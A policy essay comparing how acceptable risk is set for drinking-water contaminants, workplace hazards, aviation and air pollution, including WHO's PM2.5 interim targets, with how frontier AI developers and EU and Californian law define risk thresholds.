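Acrylamide gets into drinking water from a polymer that treatment plants use to remove dirt. In one experiment, rats that drank it developed tumours of the thyroid, womb and mammary glands. Because acrylamide can damage genes, WHO did not look for a harmless dose. It fitted a mathematical model to the number of tumours at each dose and extended the curve down to the tiny doses that people drink, where it is practically a straight line. On a straight line the limit is:

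concentration = tolerable risk ÷ risk from each microgram per litre

WHO's tolerable risk for such chemicals is one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people who drink the water for 70 years. The guideline value for acrylamide is 0.5 micrograms per litre, which implies a risk of 2 in 100,000 from each microgram:

(1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (2 ÷ 100,000) = 0.5

WHO lets governments choose a different level of risk. Using the same rat data and model, a government that accepts only a 1 in a million risk would divide the value by ten, to 0.05, and one that accepts 1 in 10,000 would multiply it by ten, to 5.

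The 1 in 100,000 figure is the upper end of the model's estimate, and WHO says the true risk is very probably lower, perhaps close to zero. No experiment can determine the true risk, because it is too small to detect. WHO also acknowledges that its models leave out much of the relevant biology, such as the body's ability to repair DNA.

In a town of 100,000 people, acrylamide at its guideline value would cause at most one extra case of cancer in 70 years. Fine particles at their guideline value would account for nearly 40 deaths a year, assuming risk rises linearly with exposure. WHO publishes both values as health guidelines, but it derived only the acrylamide value from a stated level of risk.

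Counting cases is of little use for comparing cancer with an upset stomach, so WHO uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. Analysts add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with the years of illness weighted by severity. WHO's target for drinking water is at most one millionth of a DALY per person per year. That is about 32 seconds of healthy life per person each year, or five weeks for all of Town A.

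To get from this burden to a tolerable number of cases, we divide it by the burden of one case. Suppose a stomach infection costs a hundredth of a healthy year on average, counting the rare deaths:

0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 infection per 10,000 people a year

If a case of cancer takes away seven healthy years, the same DALY target allows one case per 7 million people a year. Over 70 years, that is a risk of 1 in 100,000, so WHO's two levels match for a cancer of roughly that severity. WHO notes that its values for chemicals may not correspond directly to the DALY target, because many of them are based on evidence of a dose that does no harm.

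### Arsenic and the limits of measurement

Neither method gives a usable limit for arsenic, which occurs naturally in groundwater and causes cancer of the skin, lungs, bladder and kidneys. WHO based its provisional guideline value of 10 micrograms per litre on what laboratories can measure and treatment plants can remove.

WHO's guideline value for arsenic in drinking water, 10 micrograms per litre, was originally based on health. An expert committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had set a tolerable intake of 15 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week. With 20 per cent of that allotted to water, this works out to 13 micrograms per litre, which was rounded to 10. The committee later found that the tolerable intake was very close to a dose that might harm 1 person in 200, and withdrew it, but WHO kept the guideline value at 10. Laboratories can reliably quantify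 arsenic only down to between 1 and 10 micrograms per litre, and conventional treatment should achieve 10. Treatment plants can reach 5 with careful control, but many countries cannot achieve even 10.

The risk at that level may be large. WHO cites straight-line estimates that drinking water with 10 micrograms per litre causes a combined 30 extra cases of bladder and lung cancer per 10,000 American women and 37 per 10,000 American men. That is at least 300 times WHO's usual 1 in 100,000. By the same method, keeping the risk to 1 in 100,000 would require a limit of about 0.03 micrograms. Natural water usually contains 1 to 2 micrograms, and the most sensitive method that WHO lists cannot detect less than 0.1, so nobody could tell whether a water company was complying with that limit.

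WHO cautions that the estimates of arsenic's cancer risk may be too high. Scientists don't know how arsenic causes cancer, so they have no biological reason to prefer a straight line to a curve when relating risk to dose. Some studies of places with slightly more than 50 micrograms per litre in the water have also found no harm.

Newer evidence points towards more harm. The joint committee reassessed arsenic in October 2025 and published its conclusions in WHO's *Evaluation of certain contaminants in food*. bibra's toxicology newsletter *EFSA evaluation of glycerol* summarises the findings and reports that the committee chose a benchmark dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day for heart disease. A 60-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres of water a day at the guideline value takes in 0.33 micrograms per kilogram from the water alone. The European Food Safety Authority's *Update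 of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food* uses a reference point of 0.06, a fifth of the committee's figure. Water Online's *WHO Unveils Third Addendum To Guidelines For Drinking-Water Quality* (2026) reported that WHO issued a new edition of its guidelines in June 2026, but arsenic is not among the main changes that WHO lists.

A provisional value of this kind reflects what a water company can achieve, so meeting it gives little assurance that the water is safe. WHO acknowledges this and asks suppliers to make every effort to keep arsenic as low as reasonably possible.

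### Bands of tolerable risk

British employers have a similar legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, has attached numbers to that duty. The numbers go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). HSE did so for nuclear power in 1992 and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

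| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
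| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE justifies its figure of 1 in a million a year by comparing it with other dangers. Averaged over a lifetime, the risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, and electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because the risk is imposed on the public in the wider interest of society.

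In the middle band, an employer has to compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a measure would halve a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 workers. It would prevent an average of one death every 20 years, a benefit worth £50,000 a year. The employer couldn't refuse the measure just because it cost £60,000 a year, because the test deliberately favours safety and allows refusal only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

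HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. Nearly everything HSE regulates is in the lower two bands, where the duty to do what is reasonably practicable matters more than the limit.

Each person's risk can be small even when an accident would kill many people. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of its 20,000 neighbours. Each neighbour's average risk is 1 in 1.6 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for societal risk, the yearly chance of an event that harms many people at once. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so this plant would fail.

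HSE based its criteria on a decision about one site, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to local people, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It calls all its figures "merely guidelines".

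American aviation regulators set their limit for catastrophic failures at 1 in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues trace this limit to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document. For a passenger who flies 100 hours a year, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million.

A billion hours is 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate such a figure with test flights. Engineers can instead calculate it from the reliability of the parts. If an aircraft has three control systems, any one of which is enough to land it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

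(1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in a billion

The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. If all three share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, the true risk is about 10,000 times higher. The usefulness of a limit this strict therefore depends on how well engineers know the ways the aircraft can fail.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The main criticism of these methods is that their central numbers are conventions. Toxicologists use a factor of 10 for the difference between rats and people without having measured it for every chemical. If they had settled on 5 for each factor, the calculated limit for antimony would be 144 micrograms per litre instead of 18. WHO's cancer risk level of 1 in 100,000 is also a convention, and HSE uses different levels. Over 70 years, HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million a year adds up to 7 in 100,000,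 and its upper limit for the public adds up to 700 in 100,000. HSE's levels refer to deaths, whereas WHO's refers to cases.

When experts follow these conventions and multiply several cautious assumptions, the resulting limit may be much stricter than any of them intended. HSE notes that rules built on worst cases can impose disproportionate costs.

The usual reply is that an agency has to use some number, and that stating it has advantages. WHO can apply the same factor of 10 to a pesticide and a metal, and anyone can see when it departs from the default and ask why. Critics can also challenge the number directly. WHO doubled the default share for water after finding the old one too cautious, and a government that disagrees with a risk level of 1 in 100,000 can choose one ten times higher or lower. Koessler and colleagues argue similarly that an AI company that states its risk threshold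 in advance has less room to decide, once it sees the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. They also warn that a fixed limit gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate.

In Britain's nuclear industry, by contrast, the UK government's review found that the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable sometimes pushes risks ever lower even when the benefit is negligible. The review attributed this partly to a lack of clear direction about what level of risk is tolerable. HSE said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework. The government has since arranged for an expert panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies them, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

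The reply is more convincing for tolerable risks than for uncertainty factors. A factor of 10 stands in for a difference in sensitivity between rats and people that toxicologists could measure, and once they have, there is no reason to keep the convention. No measurement could show that 1 in 100,000 is the right risk to accept. Critics of that number can only propose another and argue that the people who bear the risk would prefer it.

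## How interim targets work in public health

Interim targets give governments a nearer level to aim for when a well-founded limit is far out of reach. Delhi's air contained an average of 102 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre in 2025-26, according to government figures that the Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported. That is about twenty times WHO's guideline value of 5. No government could close such a gap in a few years, and officials given only the guideline value may decide to ignore it.

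### From a curve to a series of steps

The second edition of WHO's air quality guidelines, published in 2000, gave no guideline value for particles. A guideline value was then supposed to be a concentration that did no harm, and researchers had found no such concentration for particles. WHO instead published a statistical model of how risk rises with exposure, and suggested that each authority estimate the risk at its own pollution levels and base its policy on the result.

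Experts met in Bonn in October 2005 to agree on the next edition, and WHO (2005) published a report of their discussion. Members from developing countries thought that air quality managers and policymakers had not received the model well, although WHO had never formally evaluated how people used its guidelines. Many members wanted explicit concentrations for governments to aim for. The group settled on a guideline value of 10 µg/m³ for PM2.5. Because pollution in developing countries was often far higher, it also proposed interim targets of 35, 25 and 15 µg/m³.

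WHO now defines an interim target as a pollutant concentration associated with a specific decrease in health risk. The ultimate objective everywhere is still to move towards the guideline value.

When WHO halved the guideline value in 2021, its experts kept the existing interim targets for two reasons. First, they wanted air quality to keep improving in heavily polluted places. Governments had shown that they could reach the targets by controlling pollution, and several had legal standards equal to one of them. Second, policymakers, campaigners and scientists in poorer countries had used the same numbers for 15 years, and the experts thought that changing them would be "confusing and unnecessary". Their only addition was the old guideline value of 10, as a fourth target.

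### What each step is worth

WHO publishes a mortality index alongside the interim targets. The index sets mortality at the guideline value to 100 and estimates mortality in the same population at each interim target.

| Level | PM2.5, yearly average (micrograms per cubic metre) | Why the experts chose it | Mortality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim target 1 | 35 | Highest average concentration in the studies of long-term exposure | 124 |
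| Interim target 2 | 25 | Above the average concentration at which those studies had found effects | 116 |
| Interim target 3 | 15 | Close to the average concentrations in those studies | 108 |
| Interim target 4 | 10 | Guideline value from 2005 to 2021 | 104 |
| Guideline value | 5 | Lowest exposure that the studies cover well | 100 |

The index assumes the same straight-line increase as the comparison of Towns A and B, 0.8 per cent more deaths for each extra microgram:

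index = 100 + 0.8 × (concentration − 5)

In a town that would have 1,000 deaths a year at the guideline value, moving from 35 to 25 would prevent 80 deaths a year, and so would moving from 25 to 15. The last two steps are half as large, and each would prevent 40 deaths a year.

The experts set the concentrations without a formula. They took the first three from notable values in the studies available in 2005, and WHO added that sustained pollution control had been shown to achieve them. Another group could reasonably have chosen 40, 30 and 20. WHO wants countries to reach the guideline value "as expeditiously as possible", but it sets no dates for the interim targets and cannot penalise a country that stays at one of them.

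WHO can revise its estimate of harm without moving the steps, because they don't depend on it. In 2005 it calculated that long-term mortality at 35 micrograms was about 15 per cent higher than at 10. The difference is 19 per cent on the 2021 figures (124 ÷ 104).

WHO also sets interim targets for single days, which fall from 75 micrograms per cubic metre through 50, 37.5 and 25 to the guideline value of 15. The mortality index at 75 is only 104, because one day of bad air does much less harm than years of it.

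### If the line bends

The relationship may not stay linear at higher concentrations, and Chen and Hoek's review found signs that the curve is steeper at low concentrations.

Suppose that each microgram between 5 and 15 adds 1.2 per cent to deaths and each one above 15 adds only 0.4 per cent. The index at 35, 25, 15, 10 and 5 would then be 120, 116, 112, 106 and 100. Moving from 35 to 25 would prevent half as many deaths as on WHO's straight line, while moving from 10 to 5 would prevent 50 per cent more. A government that went from 35 to 15 and stopped would have gained 8 of the 20 available points, compared with 16 of 24 on the straight line. With a curve of this shape, the early steps prevent fewer deaths, and stopping halfway leaves more deaths that further steps could have prevented.

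WHO also commissioned a simulation of what the targets would achieve worldwide, using a separate exposure-response function for each of five causes of death. In the baseline year, 2016, outdoor PM2.5 caused an estimated 4.2 million deaths. If every place above 35 micrograms had been at 35, there would have been 19.7 per cent fewer of these deaths in WHO's South-East Asia region and 13.8 per cent fewer in its Eastern Mediterranean region. If every place above 10, the guideline value at the time, had been at 10, there would have been 47.8 per cent fewer worldwide, or about 2 million a year. The United States would have seen no reduction, because its average exposure was already 7.

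These figures show how much the harm differs from one step to the next. They are not a forecast, because the simulation assumed that pollution fell instantly and nothing else changed.

### Countries on the ladder

China's 2012 air quality standard, the country's first to cover PM2.5, adopted the first interim target of 35 as the yearly legal limit for most areas. Monitors in 74 large cities began publishing real-time readings in 2013. The average was 72, and only three cities met the standard, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). By 2025 the national average was 28, 59 per cent lower than in 2013, as Xinhua's *China drafting new action plan for sustained air quality improvement* (2026) reported. Beijing's average fell from 89.5 to 27 over the same period, according to Caixin Global's *China tightens air quality standards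 for first time in 14 years* (2026).

The limit stayed at 35 for all of those years. China replaced it with a transitional limit of 30 on 1 March 2026, and the second interim target, 25, takes effect on 1 January 2031, according to CGTN (2026). That will be nearly two decades after China adopted the first target. The limit of 30 is not one of WHO's interim targets. The drafting group for China's standard (2025) says in its explanatory note on the draft that it chose the midpoint between 35 and 25. It wanted to push cities between 30 and 35 to keep improving and to give the rest of the country time to prepare.

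Chinese law also requires deadlines, which WHO does not set. A city that breaches the standard must draw up a plan and comply by a date that the central or provincial government sets.

Other governments started with stricter targets. Japan has had a limit of 15, the third interim target, since the late 2000s, and South Korea since 2018. The European Union adopted a directive in October 2024 that sets a limit of 10, the fourth target, which becomes binding in 2030. The drafting group says that Japan and the EU based their limits mainly on WHO's interim targets and the American standards.

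India's PM2.5 limit of 40 is looser than WHO's least strict interim target. Delhi is far above the limit, but 65 other cities met it in 2025-26, according to IANS. The government's National Clean Air Programme tracks the coarser PM10 instead. Of the programme's 130 cities, 108 had less PM10 in 2025-26 than in 2017-18, and 72 had cut it by more than 20 per cent. But only 14 cities met the PM10 limit of 60, up from six. That limit is fairly loose, since it lies between 70 and 50, the two least strict of WHO's interim targets for PM10. Research described in *India's Flagship Air Pollution Programme Is Failing* (2026) concluded that the programme had mostly failed to deliver, which suggests that setting a limit within the range of WHO's interim targets achieves little by itself.

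### Did the targets clean the air?

WHO says interim targets have helped countries reach the guideline values, but it cites no study for this. China's record is the most promising place to look for an effect, but even there the effect is hard to isolate.

Wind and rain can also clean the air, which makes it harder to tell how much policy achieved. The team at Tsinghua University adjusted its data for weather, removed dust storms, and found that PM2.5 fell by 11.7 per cent between 2020 and 2025 in 18 provinces and municipalities. *China balances economic growth and air quality improvement over past 5 yrs* (Hou, 2026) gives the government's figure for the whole country over the same period as 20 per cent. The two figures cover different areas, so weather may explain only part of the gap, but the official trend probably overstates the effect of policy.

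Adjusting for weather isolates the effect of lower emissions on air quality, but it cannot show whether a limit of 35 caused emissions to fall. The drafting group credits the standard with leading the improvement, but the measures it lists are physical ones. China closed a billion tonnes of outdated coal-mining capacity, cut the number of coal-fired boilers from almost 500,000 to under 30,000 and scrapped more than 50 million high-emission vehicles. The government might have done much of this without a WHO target.

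Sulfur dioxide offers a rough comparison with PM2.5. China had not changed its limits for this gas since 1982, and by 2015 the national average was 23 micrograms, far below the yearly limit of 60. The average still fell by 65 per cent between 2015 and 2024, while PM2.5 fell by 36 per cent. A pollutant can evidently fall sharply without pressure from its own limit. The PM2.5 limit may have contributed to the fall in sulfur dioxide, because the gas turns into particles in the air, which gave officials trying to meet that limit good reason to cut it.

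It is too early to judge the new limit of 30. China Daily's *PM2.5 falls as China advances green goals* (2026) reports that PM2.5 was 6.2 per cent lower in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier. But *China H1 2026 Air quality review*, by CREA, a research organisation that tracks energy and air pollution, reports that the share of days with good air in provincial capitals fell from 83.1 to 81.4 per cent in the first half of the year. That measure also covers pollutants other than PM2.5.

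The evidence suggests that countries can reach the interim targets and that governments find them useful enough to copy into law. It is still unknown how much cleaner the air is because WHO published them.

### A step can become a resting place

Critics of staging worry that a government or city will reach an interim target and stop. This has happened in China, where the drafting group for the standard reports that some cities lost the motivation to improve once they had met the limit of 35 micrograms. In 2024, about 74 per cent of cities complied, and roughly half of those still had more than 25 micrograms. The stalled cities were one of the group's reasons for tightening the standard.

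The national average kept falling after it passed 35, so the country as a whole did not stop at the first interim target. But an average can fall because the dirtiest cities are improving, which does not help people in a city that has stopped improving at 34.

China addressed this by publishing the next two limits together, each with a date. A city at 33 micrograms is now in breach, and its officials know they will face a limit of 25 in 2031. WHO's interim targets also show what comes next, but they have no dates, so an official can always leave the next step to a successor.

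Dates do not guarantee compliance either. The drafting group expected the number of cities that meet the PM2.5 limit to change as follows, out of 339:

| Year | Limit | Cities expected to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 194 |
| 2030 | 30 | 225 |
| 2031 | 25 | 138 |
| 2035 | 25 | 204 |

On this forecast, 40 per cent of cities will still not meet the second interim target four years after it takes effect. The government adopted the limit anyway because it wanted a standard that would push cities to improve.

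### Does a published step approve the harm?

An interim target of 35 can look like official permission for 24 per cent more deaths than at the guideline value. WHO's report of the Bonn meeting records the experts' concern that naming any single concentration, even the guideline value, might imply an "acceptable" level of harm when no level is harmless. Some members noted that the interim targets were an implicit admission that risk keeps rising with exposure. Most of the group still thought that explicit numbers would do more for public health, especially in the most polluted regions.

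They could draw on experience with the previous edition, published in 2000, in which WHO had avoided endorsing any level of harm by publishing only a model. Members from developing countries thought the model had been poorly received. *WHO Air Quality Guidelines Need to be Adopted* (Amini, 2021) describes a later joint statement, endorsed by more than a hundred medical, scientific and patient societies, that called on governments to make the guideline values and interim targets their national standards.

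The mortality index also makes it harder to present an interim target as safe. WHO published the target of 35 next to its index value of 124, so anyone can ask a minister who adopts it why the country is not moving faster. In China, CREA estimates that 156,000 fewer people would die each year if every city met the limit of 30, and 300,000 fewer if every city met 25, so stopping at 30 would mean 144,000 more deaths a year than reaching 25.

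A Chinese ministry spokesman defended the delay by saying that phasing in the limits would "mitigate the impact of the new standards on the economy and society" (Hou, 2025, *Ministry unveils draft revision of the national air quality standards*). Critics could answer that the government's own drafting group estimates the health benefits of getting the national average down to 25 by 2035 at about ten times the cost. A faster schedule would probably cost more for each death prevented, but a ten-to-one ratio may leave room for it. The published steps did not settle whether to move faster, but they gave both sides figures to use in the debate.

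### When staging works

Interim targets suit air pollution because of features that another hazard, including a frontier AI model, may lack.

Authorities can measure exposure. China's officials knew from monitoring data in 2013 that 71 of the 74 cities were in breach, and the same monitoring network later recorded the improvement. Where measurement fails, nobody can tell which step a city is on. Hindustan Times' *PM2.5 readings of 1K+ excluded from AQI* (November 2026) cited the newspaper's earlier report that more than two-thirds of Delhi's 59 monitoring stations had gone offline overnight during Diwali, which people celebrate with fireworks. India's pollution control board also confirmed that it leaves PM2.5 readings above 1,000 out of its air quality index. If the worst hours are missing from the record, a city's air can appear to improve when it hasn't.

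Each microgram of particles adds a little to the death rate, so a city that moves from 35 to 30 prevents some deaths even if it never gets any further. Particles still kill people during the years the city spends on a step, but analysts can estimate how many, and the city can still continue to the next step. Halving the chemical plant's 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of an explosion is also worthwhile, but if the plant explodes while its owners are working towards the next target, 50 people die at once and the owners no longer have a plant to make safer.

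Emissions cuts also take effect quickly enough for the officials who made them to see the results. Particles do not stay in the air for long, so concentrations fall soon after a boiler closes. Beijing was nearly as polluted in 2013 as Delhi is now, and it fell below the first interim target within 12 years. A government that has seen one step work can cite the result when it argues for the next. If the pollutant lingered for decades after its sources closed, the government would have to commit to the second step before it knew whether the first had worked.

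## How acceptable risk from frontier AI is set today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies with the strongest public models, have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The companies set capability thresholds, then judge case by case whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Neither the frameworks nor the European Union and California laws that cover these companies specify a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

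### Why companies measure capability

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm is more principled than a limit on what a model can do, because harm is what people care about. A limit on harm lets a company compare different dangers on one scale and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most. It also leaves engineers free to improve their methods, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may lock in poor ones.

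It is hard to tell whether a model is within a risk limit. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. To check this, the company would have to put numbers on the attackers, the model's help to them and society's defences. Such attacks are too rare for it to estimate the risk by counting them, as epidemiologists count deaths. The model may also help people develop vaccines, and the company would have to decide how much weight to give that benefit. Testing whether the model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure avoids these questions.

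Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The company first states how much risk it would tolerate. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly uses to make decisions about training and release. WHO similarly started from a tolerable risk of cancer to calculate a concentration of acrylamide that a laboratory can measure. It used a curve relating concentration to cancer risk. AI developers have no equivalent curve for ability and risk, so Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold but not determine it.

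In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), the American think tank IAPS tentatively suggested that companies tie an upper threshold to a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion, and a lower threshold to a hundredth of the probability they chose. These figures applied to the risk before safeguards. The ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, so a company that accepted the proposal would still have had to make most of the decision itself.

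### The three company frameworks

| Company | What triggers action | What residual risk is acceptable | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | Risk that the company believes the benefits justify | None |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Risk that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise | None |
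| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Risk that an internal review finds acceptable | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets its first threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A developer whose model reaches this threshold "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy does not define "strong" or "significantly" numerically.

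That standard is also a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, and it expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee it. Until February 2026, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise because it thought that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

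Capability can be hard to measure too, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. One way to reach the threshold is for automation to double the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress would make AI development 9 times more effective, a year at double the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

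*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company reported in November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met this threshold. The company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cities that measure air pollution do not have to decide whether to include the pollution they expect next year.

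Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. The second version, from 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework is less clear about likelihood, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

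The Critical threshold began to affect OpenAI's work in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might meet the threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

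OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The practice comes from aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its public release.

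Under a capability threshold, a model passes unless testers find a dangerous ability. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must explain why the model is safe enough. For aircraft, the limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour defines "safe enough". OpenAI has published no equivalent figure, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model.

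Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. Several of these levels refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so these levels are closer to a risk threshold than anything in the other two frameworks, but the company does not say how much expected harm is too much. Like Anthropic, it presents some of its protections as recommendations to the industry, because they would achieve little if only one developer adopted them.

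### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This threshold is a filter for models worth examining. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts.

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its section on risk acceptance, a signatory normally has to define measurable tiers of capability for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It may add estimates of risk. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable,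 and it must include a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

A company that signs the code must therefore set a criterion for acceptable risk and publish or report its reason for it, but the company chooses the level itself. In principle, one signatory could accept a hundred times as much risk as another and both would comply, if each could justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

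Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, not the voluntary code, so a company that has not signed the code must show by other means that it meets its obligations. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so officials who believe that a company has accepted too much must argue from a general duty.

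California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

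SB 53 specifies a level of harm, starting from 50 deaths, but no maximum probability. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also starts from 50 deaths but adds a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose one AI model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster of this size, and another had a 1 in 100,000 chance. HSE's criterion would rule out only the first model. SB 53 would require both developers to describe how they assess and reduce the risk, but it has no probability limit that would rule out either model. Its phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't limit how likely a real one may be.

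Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A company that makes fewer commitments in its framework has fewer it can be fined for breaking, so the fine gives it no reason to commit to a precise limit.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match European and Californian rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal decisions. Anthropic also deals with legal definitions in a separate document. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as those that threaten human existence or destabilise global systems. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's definition, but far below the level of harm that either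 company's own framework targets.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, examined whether company frameworks state a risk tolerance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

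Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its competitors on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
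| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have the least to copy in the section on analysing and evaluating risks, which includes risk tolerance. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

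For full marks, a company would have to state the maximum probability and severity of harm it accepts, then show that its capability thresholds and safeguards keep risk below that maximum. A company's safeguards, like a national air quality limit, imply a tolerance for risk even when none is stated, but Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily examine an implied tolerance. A stated figure would also make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards.

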